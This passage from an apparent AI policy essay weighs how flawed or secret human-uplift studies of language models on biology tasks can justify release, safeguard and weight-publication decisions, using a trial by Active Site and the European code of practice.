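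| No control group | Tolerable: if almost nobody succeeds with AI | Tolerable: success with AI justifies caution | Tolerable: if almost nobody succeeds with AI | Disqualifying: AI's contribution is unknown | Disqualifying: the starting rate is unknown | Tolerable: success with AI still shows the trend |

Six of the eight flaws make a study unfit to justify publishing a model's weights, but a study with any of the eight can still be a reason to switch on safeguards. Most of the six make uplift look too small, which weakens a rule-out claim much more than a rule-in claim.

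A very low success rate with AI rules out a large uplift even without a control group, so a missing control group is less serious when the decision is whether to clear a model. But if 60 of 300 people succeed with AI, the uplift could be anything up to about 20 percentage points, including zero or a negative number.

A study's marks can change if the developer uses it to support a different claim. For example, a control group that loses motivation can make a model look more dangerous than it is. This flaw is harmless when the developer wants to clear the model, but it could disqualify the study as grounds for halting development at OpenAI's Critical level.

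Flaws that are tolerable separately can also disqualify a study when combined. Suppose the true uplift is 14 percentage points and the threshold is 10. If participants are inexperienced with AI and get only 80% of the benefit, the measured uplift is 11.2 points, which is still above the threshold. The result is the same if a fifth of the control group cheat by using AI. With both flaws, the measured uplift falls to about 9 points and the model appears to pass.

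### Active Site's trial, decision by decision

How much Active Site's trial should reassure a developer depends on the smallest uplift the developer cares about. The results for the core tasks are about 38 times as likely if LLMs make no difference as if they add 10 percentage points to the success rate, but only 2.6 times as likely as if they double it.

Suppose a developer thought before the trial that there was a 10% chance of dangerous uplift. These results would reduce that to about 0.3% if "dangerous" means an uplift of 10 points, or 4% if it means a doubling. The trial leads to a different verdict for each of five decisions:

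- **Releasing a hosted model from mid-2025: usable alongside other evidence.** The trial supports a claim that these models gave novices less than 10 points of uplift. If the threshold is a doubling, 4% is below the 10% limit that might suit a hosted model. The developer still needs evidence about experts and other routes to harm. The trial cannot clear a 2026 model, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.
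- **Switching on safeguards: enough to keep them, too weak to remove them.** The main result does not show that safeguards are necessary, but a developer that adds them whenever it cannot rule out a doubling should keep them on.
- **Publishing weights: not usable as the main evidence.** With a threshold of 10 points, the statistics are strong enough even for a 1% limit. The disqualifying problems are that the trial covered only novices working alone, on one set of tasks, with the skills and tools of 2025. A larger trial of the same kind would not fix any of them.
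- **Characterising risk: usable for one step of the calculation.** An analyst can use the results for novices' laboratory work if the estimate includes the full interval and a further allowance for newer models. The number of attempts and the success rates at other steps have to come from elsewhere.
- **Setting a threshold: useful.** The control group's success rate was only about a third of what the researchers had expected, so a doubling would have meant fewer than 7 more successes per 100 people instead of about 19. A threshold should therefore specify a difference in percentage points as well as a ratio.

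The trial is of little use for deciding when to start building safeguards, because a single trial cannot show a trend.

### Would fixed standards slow urgent action?

A developer or government may need to act before any trial can finish. If a rule required strong evidence for every action, a dangerous model could stay on the market without safeguards while researchers recruited participants.

When the possible harm is severe, a rule can require strong evidence to clear a model but not to restrict it. If filters stay on until a study rules out dangerous uplift, a slow trial delays only their removal. The European code similarly recognises the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data.

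The need for speed limits which studies a developer can use. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, while Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. A developer would need to complete such a trial before the final model was ready and use quicker tests to check whether the result still applied. The code allows this by letting developers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

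The objection is stronger when waiting does serious harm, as when a model could help hospitals defend themselves against a wave of cyber-attacks. Wrongly withholding the model would then do much more harm than usual, so the developer could justify releasing it at a higher probability of danger. A plan cannot anticipate every such emergency, but it should at least specify who may override it and require them to publish their reasons and a date for reviewing the decision.

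Standards also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI development, so a rule should specify the questions a plan must answer and leave the list of suitable tests to guidance that regulators can revise more quickly.

### Can outsiders check secret evidence?

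Developers may withhold details of a biological test that could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Critics could therefore argue that a standard of evidence is pointless because nobody outside the company can check whether a study meets it.

However, most of what outsiders need to know is not dangerous. They can check much of the match between a study and a decision from the number of participants, the overall success rates, the control condition, the model version, the threshold and the date of the plan, none of which reveals an attack plan or a laboratory protocol.

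Several arrangements already exist for handling dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party in the model report. California requires developers that remove information from their published documents to describe and justify the removal where they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Under the European code, the EU's AI Office receives all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, while the public may get only a summary.

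A developer could also give the third party its plan before the trial begins. The third party could later confirm, without publishing anything sensitive, that the developer had not changed the threshold after seeing the results.

These arrangements work only if the checker is independent and has enough access. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A government institute that sees only the developer's own summary could miss a similar problem. NTI's working group cannot provide this check because its members may discuss only public information.

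Sometimes even the success rates are sensitive, because results for each step of an attack could show where AI helps most. The public may then see only a verdict and a third party's statement, which is weaker evidence than a study that other researchers can examine. The European code sensibly requires a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Regulators could apply the same rule to secret trials, so that a developer with less outside checking would have to show that uplift was further below the threshold.
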